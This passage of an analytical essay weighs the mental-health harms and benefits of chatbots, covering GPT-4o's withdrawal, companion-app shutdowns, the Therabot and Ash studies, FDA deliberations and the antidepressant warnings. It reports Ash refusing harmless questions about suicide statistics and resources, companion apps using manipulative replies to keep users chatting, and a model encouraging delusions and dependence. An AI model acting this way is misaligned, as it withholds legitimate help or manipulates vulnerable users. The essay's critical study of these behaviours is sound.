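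OpenAI cited no harm rate in its announcement. The reasons it gave were low usage and the wish to focus on more popular models. Safety may also have played a part, since OpenAI had previously claimed that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. The case is therefore evidence of what users can lose when a model is withdrawn, but not of how a threshold would work.

### What the protesters wrote

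The removal started a protest on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks; some did both. One user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice.

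Lai also found that, of the 31 posts that described a loss of choice with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% argued in terms of users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The language of grief showed no such pattern. This suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model, and a company can change how it removes a model even if it can't keep it. But 31 posts is a small sample, and people who feel strongly about their rights may be more likely to write "forced".

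In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the protest until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Among the posts with a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and 1% asked for compensation or another remedy.

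Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to code the posts. The reliability checks so far cover only the coding of the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts that one person recoded, so the percentages are provisional. The timing of the posts is more certain. Activity peaked around the final retirement in February, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and most users had already moved to newer models.

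The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and "cried all morning".

### Replika, Soulmate and Character.AI

Users of *companion apps*, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, had similar experiences earlier. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide, without warning. Chatbots that had flirted with users began replying "let's change the subject". Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

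De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the app update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posts containing phrases from a mental health dictionary, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. Its users got only about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, asked 58 of them about the loss. Most described it as a metaphorical or literal death, and most coped by saving their companion's personality and recreating it on another platform.

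After several lawsuits, Character.AI, where users talk to AI characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, explicitly to protect young people. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, with further reductions to follow (Fortune, 2025). *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban "a much-needed intervention" but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell".

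### Grief and clinical harm

These cases leave little doubt that some people grieve when a company withdraws or changes their chatbot. They are much weaker evidence that withdrawals cause clinical harm, such as a depressive episode, a hospital admission or a suicide attempt. Lai and Wu studied protest and didn't assess anyone's health. Banks asked about experiences and coping. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a Berkeley bioethics professor's warning that the Character.AI ban could lead some children to self-harm or suicide, but the warning doesn't show that it did.

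The Replika posts are the closest to clinical evidence. The share with mental health phrases rose fivefold, but there were only four such posts before the change, so the plausible range is about twofold to fourteenfold. The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so distressed people may have come to the forum while contented ones stayed away. The researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects and found that 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, 32 of which blamed changes in Replika. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their study can't establish causation.

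They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn their old companion on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 51 when the imagined update made the companion cold and 8 when it changed nothing. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the imagined change caused the difference, but people may be bad at predicting their own grief, and mourning isn't an illness.

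All the forum and social media samples consist of people who chose to write about their loss. They leave out people who switched without difficulty, were too unwell to post, or deleted their posts before the researchers collected them. They may also leave out the people who benefited most from the withdrawal, such as anyone who recovered from delusions GPT-4o had encouraged but didn't post about it under #keep4o. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study equal less than 1% of 900,000 users, so they can't show how common any reaction was.

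A developer could get better evidence by withdrawing a model from a randomly chosen half of its users first and from the rest a few weeks later. Suppose 900,000 people use the model and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning in a normal week, or about 675 people in each half. By comparing the two halves, the developer would probably detect a 15% increase within one week. The developer would still have to follow up with users, because people who have lost a chatbot they trusted may stop confiding in ChatGPT or stop using it.

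### A one-off cost against a continuing one

Withdrawing a model causes most of its replacement harm around the time of the switch. Keeping a riskier model causes additional harm every week. If the developer could keep the old model indefinitely, the two would balance after:

> break-even time in weeks = serious harms caused by the switch / extra serious harms per week from keeping the old model

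Suppose 900,000 people still use the old model. Losing it would seriously harm one in 20,000 of them, or 45 people. Each week, the old model causes one more serious harm per 300,000 users than its replacement would, or three in total. All these rates are invented.

| Serious harms from switching | Extra harms per week from keeping the model | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 | 15 weeks |
| 450 | 3 | 150 weeks |
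| 45 | 0.3 | 150 weeks |
| 45 | 30 | 1.5 weeks |

In the first row, withdrawing the model prevents 156 serious harms over a year and causes 45. A tenfold error in either estimate could mean that withdrawal causes more serious harms than it prevents, and nobody has measured either rate well enough to rule out such an error.

The calculation also assumes that everyone moves to the safer model. If a quarter of users instead recreate their companion on a service as risky as the old model, the withdrawal prevents only 2.25 harms a week, and the break-even time rises to 20 weeks.

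The table doesn't include grief, although it is the best-documented effect of withdrawal. If 5% of the 900,000 users grieved for several weeks, 45,000 people would be affected. Leaving them out favours withdrawal, but including them requires deciding how much grief is as bad as one serious harm.

Companies retire most models eventually, so keeping one a little longer usually postpones the switch rather than avoiding it. The delay is then worthwhile only if it makes the switch less harmful. Suppose two weeks' notice would reduce the 45 switching harms by a fifth, and eight weeks' notice would reduce them by 40%:

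| Notice | Extra harms while the old model remains | Harms from switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| 8 weeks | 24 | 27 | 51 |

With these numbers, a short delay helps, but a long one does more harm than good. The longer notice would be better if the model were only slightly riskier, but even two weeks would be far too long if it caused 30 extra harms a week.

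More people are also likely to depend on a model as time passes. OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update within days, probably before many people had become attached to it, while GPT-4o had been the default for more than a year when OpenAI first removed it. A threshold therefore causes less replacement harm if it triggers a withdrawal in the first days or weeks after launch. Later, a developer may reasonably tolerate a somewhat higher failure rate before withdrawing a model than it would have before releasing it, because withdrawal would now itself harm users.

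### Making the switch less harmful

Companies have handled the transition in very different ways:

| Change | Warning | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | Return to the old version after seven weeks, if they had joined before February |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | About a week | Say goodbye and recreate their companion elsewhere |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Announced with the GPT-5 launch | Use GPT-4o again within days, if they paid |
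| Character.AI for minors, November 2025 | 27 days, with daily time limits | Make videos, stories and streams with the characters |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Adjust the tone of newer models |

The cases don't show which approach works best, because the users and products differed and nobody measured their health in comparable ways.

Notice gives people time to say goodbye, find other support and organise, but it doesn't prevent anger, as the February protests show. KQED reports that Character.AI used the period before its ban to offer teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources. This seems more useful than an announcement alone, since a teenager who loses a confidant needs other support.

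Keeping the old model available alongside the new ones lets people switch when they are ready. After GPT-4o returned in August, its paying users had six months to try its successors. Few people still chose it by the end, and they were probably the most attached, so a small remaining share doesn't mean that little harm remains.

**Gradual limits**, like those at Character.AI, avoid a sudden break and immediately reduce exposure to the riskier product. They may still distress users, because each reduction reminds them that they will lose the chatbot. In the break-even calculation, gradual limits would help if they lowered both the weekly harm and the harm of the final switch.

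**Export** lets users take their conversations or a character's personality to another service. On 15 July 2026, when new Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect, Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features immediately. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, according to Sixth Tone. Export may preserve something valuable, but it may also move an unhealthy attachment to a less safe service.

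The evidence is mixed on whether keeping access to the old chatbot helps users. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the option to return to the old companion reduced imagined mourning from 51 to 39 points. But in an analysis of about 800 Reddit posts about the end of relationships with chatbots, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed they could reverse the loss often kept trying to repair their companion. One user, who repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot, described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain". Users who had ended the relationship themselves were more likely to find closure, though they may have been readier to leave in the first place.

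Both findings could be right. Being able to return to the old companion may relieve the immediate shock, while not knowing whether it will ever come back may prolong the grief. If so, this would favour preserving access until a fixed end date, and restoring the actual model rather than leaving users to imitate it. OpenAI said in January that nothing would change for developers who used GPT-4o through its programming interface, but Wu notes that on 17 February it removed the version that tracked ChatGPT's. The latest fixed version still available there dated from November 2024, so it wasn't the model that ChatGPT users had just lost.

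A developer can also keep the model but send risky conversations to a safer one, as OpenAI did. If this prevented two of the three extra harms a week in the example, the break-even time would rise from 15 to 45 weeks. However, such switching partly replaces the model, and some people experience it as a loss. In 21% of the posts with demands in Wu's study, people objected to such switching or to other changes in the model's behaviour.

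### Does this reward companies for building attachment?

If replacement harm counts as a reason to keep a model, a company can protect a risky product by making people depend on it. In the example, a design that made switching models ten times as harmful would extend the break-even time from 15 weeks to 150. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. On this view, the protests are a sign of a safety problem.

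Some companies do seem to design for attachment. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a working paper, which De Freitas also co-wrote, on how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Many apps used emotionally manipulative replies to prolong the conversation, and these sometimes increased activity after the goodbye up to 14-fold. It would be perverse if such tactics made an app harder to withdraw.

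But ignoring replacement harm would punish the users, who didn't design the product and may already be vulnerable. It would also undercount the harm, because their distress is real even if the company profited from causing it. A developer can reduce the perverse incentive by closing a risky model to new users while helping existing users leave. Replika did the first part when it restored the old version only for people who had joined before the change.

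The incentive changes more fundamentally if the developer counts replacement harm before launch. The developer will probably retire the new model one day, so any attachment users form to it is likely to cause harm later. Suppose a developer expects a model to remain in use for two years and its withdrawal to cause 450 serious harms. That adds about 4.3 harms a week over the two years, more than the three a week that made the old model in the example riskier than its replacement. Users' attachment, which would later be a reason to keep the model, would then be a reason not to release it or to make it less possessive first.

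## Mental-health benefits against harms: chatbots in trials and in use

The break-even calculation for withdrawing a model left out the people the model helps, as does any release rule based only on failures. Weighing the benefits requires evidence that they exist and an estimate of what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

### What randomised trials have found

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on expert-written dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the researchers enrolled 210 adults who reported clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks.

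After four weeks, depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.13 points among people using Therabot and by 2.63 points among those on the waiting list. The best estimate of Therabot's effect is therefore the difference, 3.5 points. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average reduction of 51% in depressive symptoms, but this includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. At four weeks, people on the waiting list had improved 43% as much as those using Therabot.

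Even 3.5 points may be too high, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, and some may put off looking for other help because a treatment is coming. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau call for studies with an active control group and a comparison with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

The trial also tested Therabot under close supervision. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. Participants sent about 26,000 messages, so staff corrected about 50 per 100,000 replies. That is higher than GPT-5.4's rate of 32 per 100,000 for emotional reliance, but the definitions differ, and nearly all of Therabot's conversations were presumably about mental health. Nobody watches most chatbot conversations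 as they happen, and the Dartmouth researchers caution that generative AI can become dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

The Therabot trial was too small to measure rare harms. Even if none of its 106 Therabot users had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%, or one person in 35, by the rule of three. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the researchers would have needed about 30,000 users with no cases of serious harm.

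*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports a larger trial of a general-purpose chatbot, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in 2025. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether it answered in text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

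The trial's most often repeated finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't control how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Every group had ChatGPT, so the trial can compare ways of using it but can't show whether people would have been better or worse off without it. It was also too small to detect rare crises.

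### Ash on published tests

The American company Slingshot AI built the chatbot Ash for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared Ash with six general-purpose models on published tests and then audited 20,000 of its real conversations.

One test uses 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and used a language model to judge whether the answers were harmful. Ash gave harmful answers 6% of the time, compared with 17% for the best of the other models and 52% for the worst, GPT-5.1. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation" to the prompts, Ash's rate rose to 12% overall, and from 0.4% to 10% on self-harm and suicide. On two other tests, nearly every model scored close to 100%.

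Ash's low rate may partly reflect a tendency to avoid answering. In a test of 30 questions about suicide, it gave a direct answer only 11% of the time. It usually declined to answer the harmless question of how many Americans die by suicide each year. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25% of runs, compared with 74–100% for the other models. However, when the user wrote "I am having suicidal thoughts" and asked for advice, Ash answered directly in 93% of runs, more often than any other model. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that directness isn't a measure of safety. Directness may still affect the benefit, because a chatbot that avoids many harmful answers by declining to respond can also withhold useful information.

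The researchers queried every model without the safeguards its company normally adds, so the results compare the models themselves, not what a user of Ash or ChatGPT would see.

### Ash in 20,000 real conversations

Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects a risk. The chatbot can also recommend a crisis line in its reply. To find cases these safeguards missed, the researchers had a language model judge each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier hadn't.

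The judge flagged 800 conversations, and the classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of these, Ash itself had provided crisis resources. In the other three, all about self-harm rather than suicide, the user got none.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no risk at all. Other denominators give very different results:

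| Denominator | Conversations | Share with no crisis resources |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Flagged, without those that clinicians cleared | 536 | 0.56% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier had missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The third row comes closest to the share of risk cases that both safeguards missed. It is probably still too low, because it rests on the assumption that all 456 conversations the classifier flagged involved a real risk, and no clinician checked them in this part of the audit. On the same assumption, the classifier alone missed 80 of 536 cases, or 15%. If only half of the 456 involved a real risk, it missed 80 of 308, or 26%.

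Clinicians in the audit wouldn't have seen a case that both the judge and the classifier overlooked, so the researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the automated systems had found. Six involved a risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in each.

From this, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that at most 0.5% of all conversations are missed cases. But only 1% of the conversations involved a risk, so Ash could miss half of those and still be within that limit. Zero failures in the six cases alone is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 39%. A useful check would need hundreds of confirmed cases, which would require tens of thousands of randomly chosen conversations or a well-designed oversample.

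Slingshot has an obvious interest in the result. It employs four of the six researchers and has helped fund the work of a fifth. Such involvement is common in this field. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, describe an exploratory randomised trial in which all 15 researchers worked for Woebot Health, which makes mental health chatbots. Company involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, and Slingshot's researchers counted all three failures against Ash although each had mitigating circumstances. But the conversations are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't repeat the audit. The audit also includes only users who agreed to share their data for research, and doesn't cover delusions, mania or dependence.

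One of the three failures shows that a failure rate can differ greatly from a harm rate. A user with an urge to cut themselves talked to Ash, which calmed the situation without mentioning a crisis line. The user later wrote that "the urge went away". The audit correctly recorded a failure because Ash didn't follow the protocol, but the conversation may have prevented an injury.

### What people say after a crisis

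Many people say a chatbot helped them in a crisis. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. They also interviewed 16 experts, including clinicians and patient advocates. About two thirds of the 53 adults had used ChatGPT.

Most respondents (79%) were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers count as a sign of de-escalation. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" that had calmed them until they could phone their therapist in the morning.

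Nobody reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person found the repeated suggestion frustrating and went to bed. This casts doubt on the Ash audit's measure, which counts mentioning a crisis line as success, and on any release rule that does the same. Ajmani and colleagues cite research finding that helplines help people who call them, so it makes sense for a chatbot to offer one. But a developer could reach a 100% pass rate on this measure even if almost nobody called the number its chatbot offered.

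These accounts can't show how often chatbots help. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and accepted only people who had already used AI in a crisis. People who gave up on a chatbot after one bad answer had less reason to take a 45-minute survey about it, and people who had died could not take it. If a chatbot prevented ten suicides and contributed to ten others, a survey could reach only the ten people who survived. Lawsuits and news reports have the opposite bias, because they cover deaths and rarely include suicides that were prevented.

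A person who says that a chatbot saved their life may also be wrong. Suicidal urges often pass, and the respondent who waited until morning might have done so without ChatGPT. Only four of the 53 respondents described active suicidal thoughts, so the study contains little evidence about suicide. Five of the study's ten authors work for Microsoft, which sells the chatbot Copilot.

### What users would otherwise have done

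The effect of a chatbot is the difference between what happened and the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without it. Some users would otherwise have no help, because too few providers are available or because a crisis comes at night, when therapists are asleep. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, says the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

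For others, the alternative to a chatbot is talking to a person. In the crisis survey, 32% of respondents said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time, but 33% feared being judged and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. People in the last two groups may have had someone to talk to and chosen the chatbot instead. The survey didn't measure how many of them would eventually have phoned a friend without the chatbot and how many would have told no one.

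The size of the benefit depends greatly on what people would have without the chatbot. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Caroline Pearson, whose institute reviews the evidence on digital health products, told the committee that such tools help most when people aren't getting any other care. A chatbot can also change that alternative over time. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients whose relationships with AI had undermined their plans to see more people.

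If OpenAI holds back an update, users keep the previous version of ChatGPT. They have a chatbot either way, so the benefit of having one can't justify releasing a version that fails more often. That benefit becomes relevant when a company or a court considers closing a service, as Character.AI did for teenagers, or when a limit is so strict that no available version meets it.

### A worked example

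Doctors often compare benefits and risks with two numbers. The *number needed to treat* (NNT) is how many people have to receive a treatment for one more of them to benefit. The *number needed to harm* (NNH) is how many have to receive it for one more to be harmed:

> NNT = 1 / (share who recover with the treatment − share who recover without it)
>
> NNH = 1 / (share harmed with the treatment − share harmed without it)

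The average results from the Therabot trial aren't enough to calculate an NNT, because a difference of 3.5 points could mean that every user improved by 3.5 points more, or that a quarter improved by 14 points more and the rest gained nothing. No study provides an NNH for serious harm from a chatbot.

Suppose 100,000 people with depression use a chatbot, 30,000 of them recover within a few months, and 100 come to serious harm. All the figures in this example are invented. Without the chatbot, the results depend on what the same 100,000 people would have done:

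| Alternative | Recover without the chatbot | Seriously harmed without it | Chatbot's effect on recoveries | Chatbot's effect on serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 110 | +10,000 | −10 |
| Confide in a friend | 27,000 | 80 | +3,000 | +20 |
| See a therapist | 40,000 | 50 | −10,000 | +50 |

Compared with nothing, the chatbot both helps more people and harms fewer. Compared with a therapist, it does worse on both counts. Real users are a mixture:

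| Would do nothing / confide in a friend / see a therapist | Extra recoveries | NNT | Extra serious harms | NNH | Recoveries per serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 5,900 | 17 | 5 | 20,000 | 1,180 |
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 1,200 | 83 | 20 | 5,000 | 60 |
| 20% / 40% / 40% | −800 | None | 26 | 3,800 | None |

The chatbot is identical in all three rows, with the same failure rate, the same number of users who recover and the same 100 who come to harm. Yet many people would want to keep the product in the first row available, while the one in the last row makes its users worse off on average. Nobody has measured this mixture for ChatGPT, Claude or Ash.

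Researchers could estimate how much chatbots help, compared with what users would otherwise have done, by adding control groups to future trials. One group could receive no treatment, another a list of local services and a weekly phone call, and a third sessions with a therapist. The trials could measure the chatbot's benefit over each alternative, and researchers could ask new users which alternative they would have chosen, before they form an opinion of the chatbot. Serious harms would still be too rare for such trials to measure, so researchers would have to estimate their rates from much larger datasets.

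The same arithmetic can compare an update with the version it replaces. If, among 100,000 users, the new version raised recoveries from 30,000 to 30,100 and serious harms from 100 to 105, the NNT would be 1,000 and the NNH 20,000, or 20 additional recoveries for each additional serious harm. The developer couldn't credit the update with the thousands of recoveries the old version already produced.

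### Whether benefits to many can offset harm to a few

Even with perfect figures, someone has to decide whether 60 recoveries justify one death. One argument for accepting such a trade is that if a regulator blocks a chatbot that would have prevented more suicides than it contributed to, people die who would otherwise have lived, and they didn't consent either. Jacobson told the FDA's committee not to expect perfection and compared chatbots with self-driving cars, which are judged against human drivers.

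The main objection is that the benefits and harms go to different people. A patient who takes a drug with a known risk has usually heard about it and hopes to gain personally, whereas a user with an undiagnosed psychotic illness who asks ChatGPT about a strange coincidence has not agreed to any such risk. Many small improvements also don't obviously outweigh a death. If 10,000 people each feel slightly better for a month, none of them has gained nearly as much as the person who died has lost.

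Warning users about the risks is a partial answer at best. Thomas Hull of Slingshot told the committee that Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they should use it alongside professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, doubted that people who avoid therapy would follow such warnings. A person having a delusion may also be unable to weigh a risk, however clearly the company explains it.

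The argument for offsetting is more convincing if everyone faces about the same odds. In the first mixture, a user who knew only that they were depressed might accept a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious harm for a 1 in 17 chance of recovery. But some users may face much worse odds than the average. Suppose the five extra harms all fall on the same 1,000 users, who are prone to psychosis. Their NNH is 200, so their risk is 100 times the average, and other people's recoveries don't reduce it.

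Benefits can justify only those harms that the developer couldn't have prevented without losing the benefits. If a developer could prevent four of the five extra harms by sending these users' conversations to a safer model, the 5,900 recoveries would be a reason to keep the chatbot, but they wouldn't justify leaving out the safeguard. This suggests judging a release on both its total effect and its effect on the most vulnerable group the developer can identify.

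### The FDA committee and the chatbots it left out

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should require from chatbots that treat mental illness. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case the committee discussed, in which a patient with major depression refuses therapy but is willing to try a prescription chatbot at home. Without the chatbot, this patient would probably get no therapy, which is the most favourable comparison for a chatbot.

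The members still wanted better control groups than waiting lists, trial participants who resemble real patients, and measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms. They also wanted trials to start with clinicians supervising the device's use and to report how often it misses safety events. They considered it much riskier to sell such a chatbot without a prescription, and riskier still to let it diagnose people. They were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and asked for even stronger evidence for children. The FDA's summaries of the meeting record no proposed limit on missed safety events and no acceptable ratio of benefits to harms.

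The committee's advice covered only products that their makers intend as treatments or diagnostic tools. The chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded broadly available AI tools at the start of the meeting. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that under American law, software counts as a medical device mainly because of its intended use, and that apps that merely encourage a healthy lifestyle don't count. By then, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none for mental health.

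A chatbot whose maker claims it treats depression may therefore need a clinical trial, while ChatGPT, which far more people in distress use, doesn't. One argument for this difference is that a claim to treat an illness attracts sicker people, encourages them to trust the product and may lead them to give up a treatment that works. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted rigorous trials for any AI therapy tool, and warned that companies could cite an FDA authorisation in their defence when patients seek redress.

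But strict rules that apply only to specialised tools may push people towards general ones. Jacobson opposed rigid or prescription-only rules partly because so many people already use unregulated language models, and wanted the FDA to support specialised systems with human oversight and crisis procedures. Hull, whose company sells Ash as a wellness app, asked the committee to affirm that such products are low risk. Zuckerman rejected the distinction between wellness apps and medical devices, because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. She is right that a label doesn't control who uses a product. But if every chatbot that people confide in needed a clinical trial, nearly all chatbots would need one.

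A workable compromise might require only companies that claim to treat an illness to prove a benefit, but hold every widely used chatbot to the same standard for responding to people in crisis. That standard could even be stricter for general chatbots, because more people use them. At the 2% failure rate from the first worked example, a specialised tool used by 100,000 people in crisis each week would fail 2,000 of them, compared with 24,000 for ChatGPT.

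Frequent updates are a problem for both kinds of product, since a trial tests one version. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 Instant after four weeks, half the length of the Therabot trial. Zuckerman thought that evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Jacobson proposed that developers test each version themselves while the FDA audits their process, which is roughly Meta's arrangement with EY. His proposal would have the same gap unless the auditors also checked the test results against patients' health.

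## How medicine handled rare harms: antidepressants and a rotavirus vaccine

The FDA's committee named no acceptable ratio of benefits to harms for chatbots, but American health officials have weighed benefits against harms for other products. In 2004, the FDA kept antidepressants available to young people with a warning, although trials suggested that the drugs caused suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about one patient in 50. In 1999, officials stopped recommending a rotavirus vaccine that caused a bowel obstruction in about one or two infants in 10,000. That harm led to the vaccine's withdrawal, although it was 100 to 200 times rarer than the harm suggested by the antidepressant trials.

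### A warning instead of a withdrawal

The antidepressant estimate came from 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine drugs, which lasted up to four months and included more than 4,400 children and adolescents. The FDA's advisory of 15 October 2004, *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*, reports that 4% of patients taking a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

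The FDA needed the placebo groups to learn that about half of the 4% would have had these thoughts anyway. *Suicide Attempts Among Patients Starting Depression Treatment With Medications or Psychotherapy* (2007) shows that the drug group alone could be misleading, because suicide attempts followed the same pattern over time whether people started medication or psychotherapy. This is probably because people seek treatment when they are at their worst. They may also turn to a chatbot at such times, and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% has no placebo group.

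Only one of the trials showed a statistically significant increase in suicidality. When the trials were pooled, the risk was 1.95 times as high with a drug as with a placebo, with a 95% range of 1.28 to 2.98. But companies had run most of these trials to find out whether the drugs worked, not whether they made patients suicidal. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, adds that most company trials exclude actively suicidal patients, and that "suicidality" combines passing thoughts with suicide attempts, although thoughts are a poor predictor of later suicide. No patient in the trials died by suicide, but if half of them took a drug, the true rate among those taking one could still be as high as about one in 730.

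Fifteen of the 23 members of an FDA advisory committee recommended a boxed warning, the agency's strongest, according to Psychiatric Times. The FDA ordered the warning and a guide for patients. It told doctors to weigh the risk against the clinical need, and recommended that they prescribe the smallest practical number of tablets and that families watch patients daily. A later analysis found a smaller risk and a much larger benefit. About one in ten young patients with depression improved because of the drug, while one in 112 reported suicidal behaviour because of it, according to Scientific American's *Benefits of Antidepressants Outweigh Risk of Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents*.

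In 2007, the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reports that, compared with a placebo, the drugs led to five more cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 people aged 18 to 24. They made little difference for people aged 25 to 64 and led to six fewer cases per 1,000 among those 65 and older. In a group with equal numbers of the youngest and oldest adults, the drugs would appear slightly protective on average. A chatbot threshold based on the average harm rate across all users could hide harm to teenagers in the same way.

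### Did the warning cost lives?

Before the warning, doctors were diagnosing more young people with depression and prescribing them more antidepressants. Singh, Prakash and colleagues describe how these trends substantially reversed afterwards, and some studies found that prescribing shifted from family doctors to psychiatrists. In 2007, Gibbons and colleagues linked a 22% fall in prescriptions to an increase in youth suicides. A more recent systematic review by Soumerai and colleagues, quoted by Pies, found "significant unintended reductions in mental health care" after the warnings, along with marked increases in suicide deaths and psychiatric drug poisonings.

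Critics reject this account. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* says the link Gibbons and colleagues drew is incorrect. *Duty to Warn* defends the warning as empirically justified and points out that randomised trials isolate a drug's risks better than observational studies do. After similar warnings in Europe, use of the main type of antidepressant rose in the UK but fell slightly in the Netherlands, according to *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*, which doesn't claim that the warnings caused either change.

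The evidence that antidepressants increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour in some young people comes from randomised trials. It is stronger than the evidence against the warning, which comes mainly from comparing periods before and after it, when much else may have changed. Poisonings are also an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, since some are accidents and many attempts involve other methods. Still, the risk could be real and the warning could also have caused deaths by keeping depressed teenagers from treatment.

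The FDA's warning reached the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. A chatbot developer could show a new warning to a randomly chosen half of its users and find out whether those users stopped mentioning suicide, looked for other help or stopped using the chatbot.

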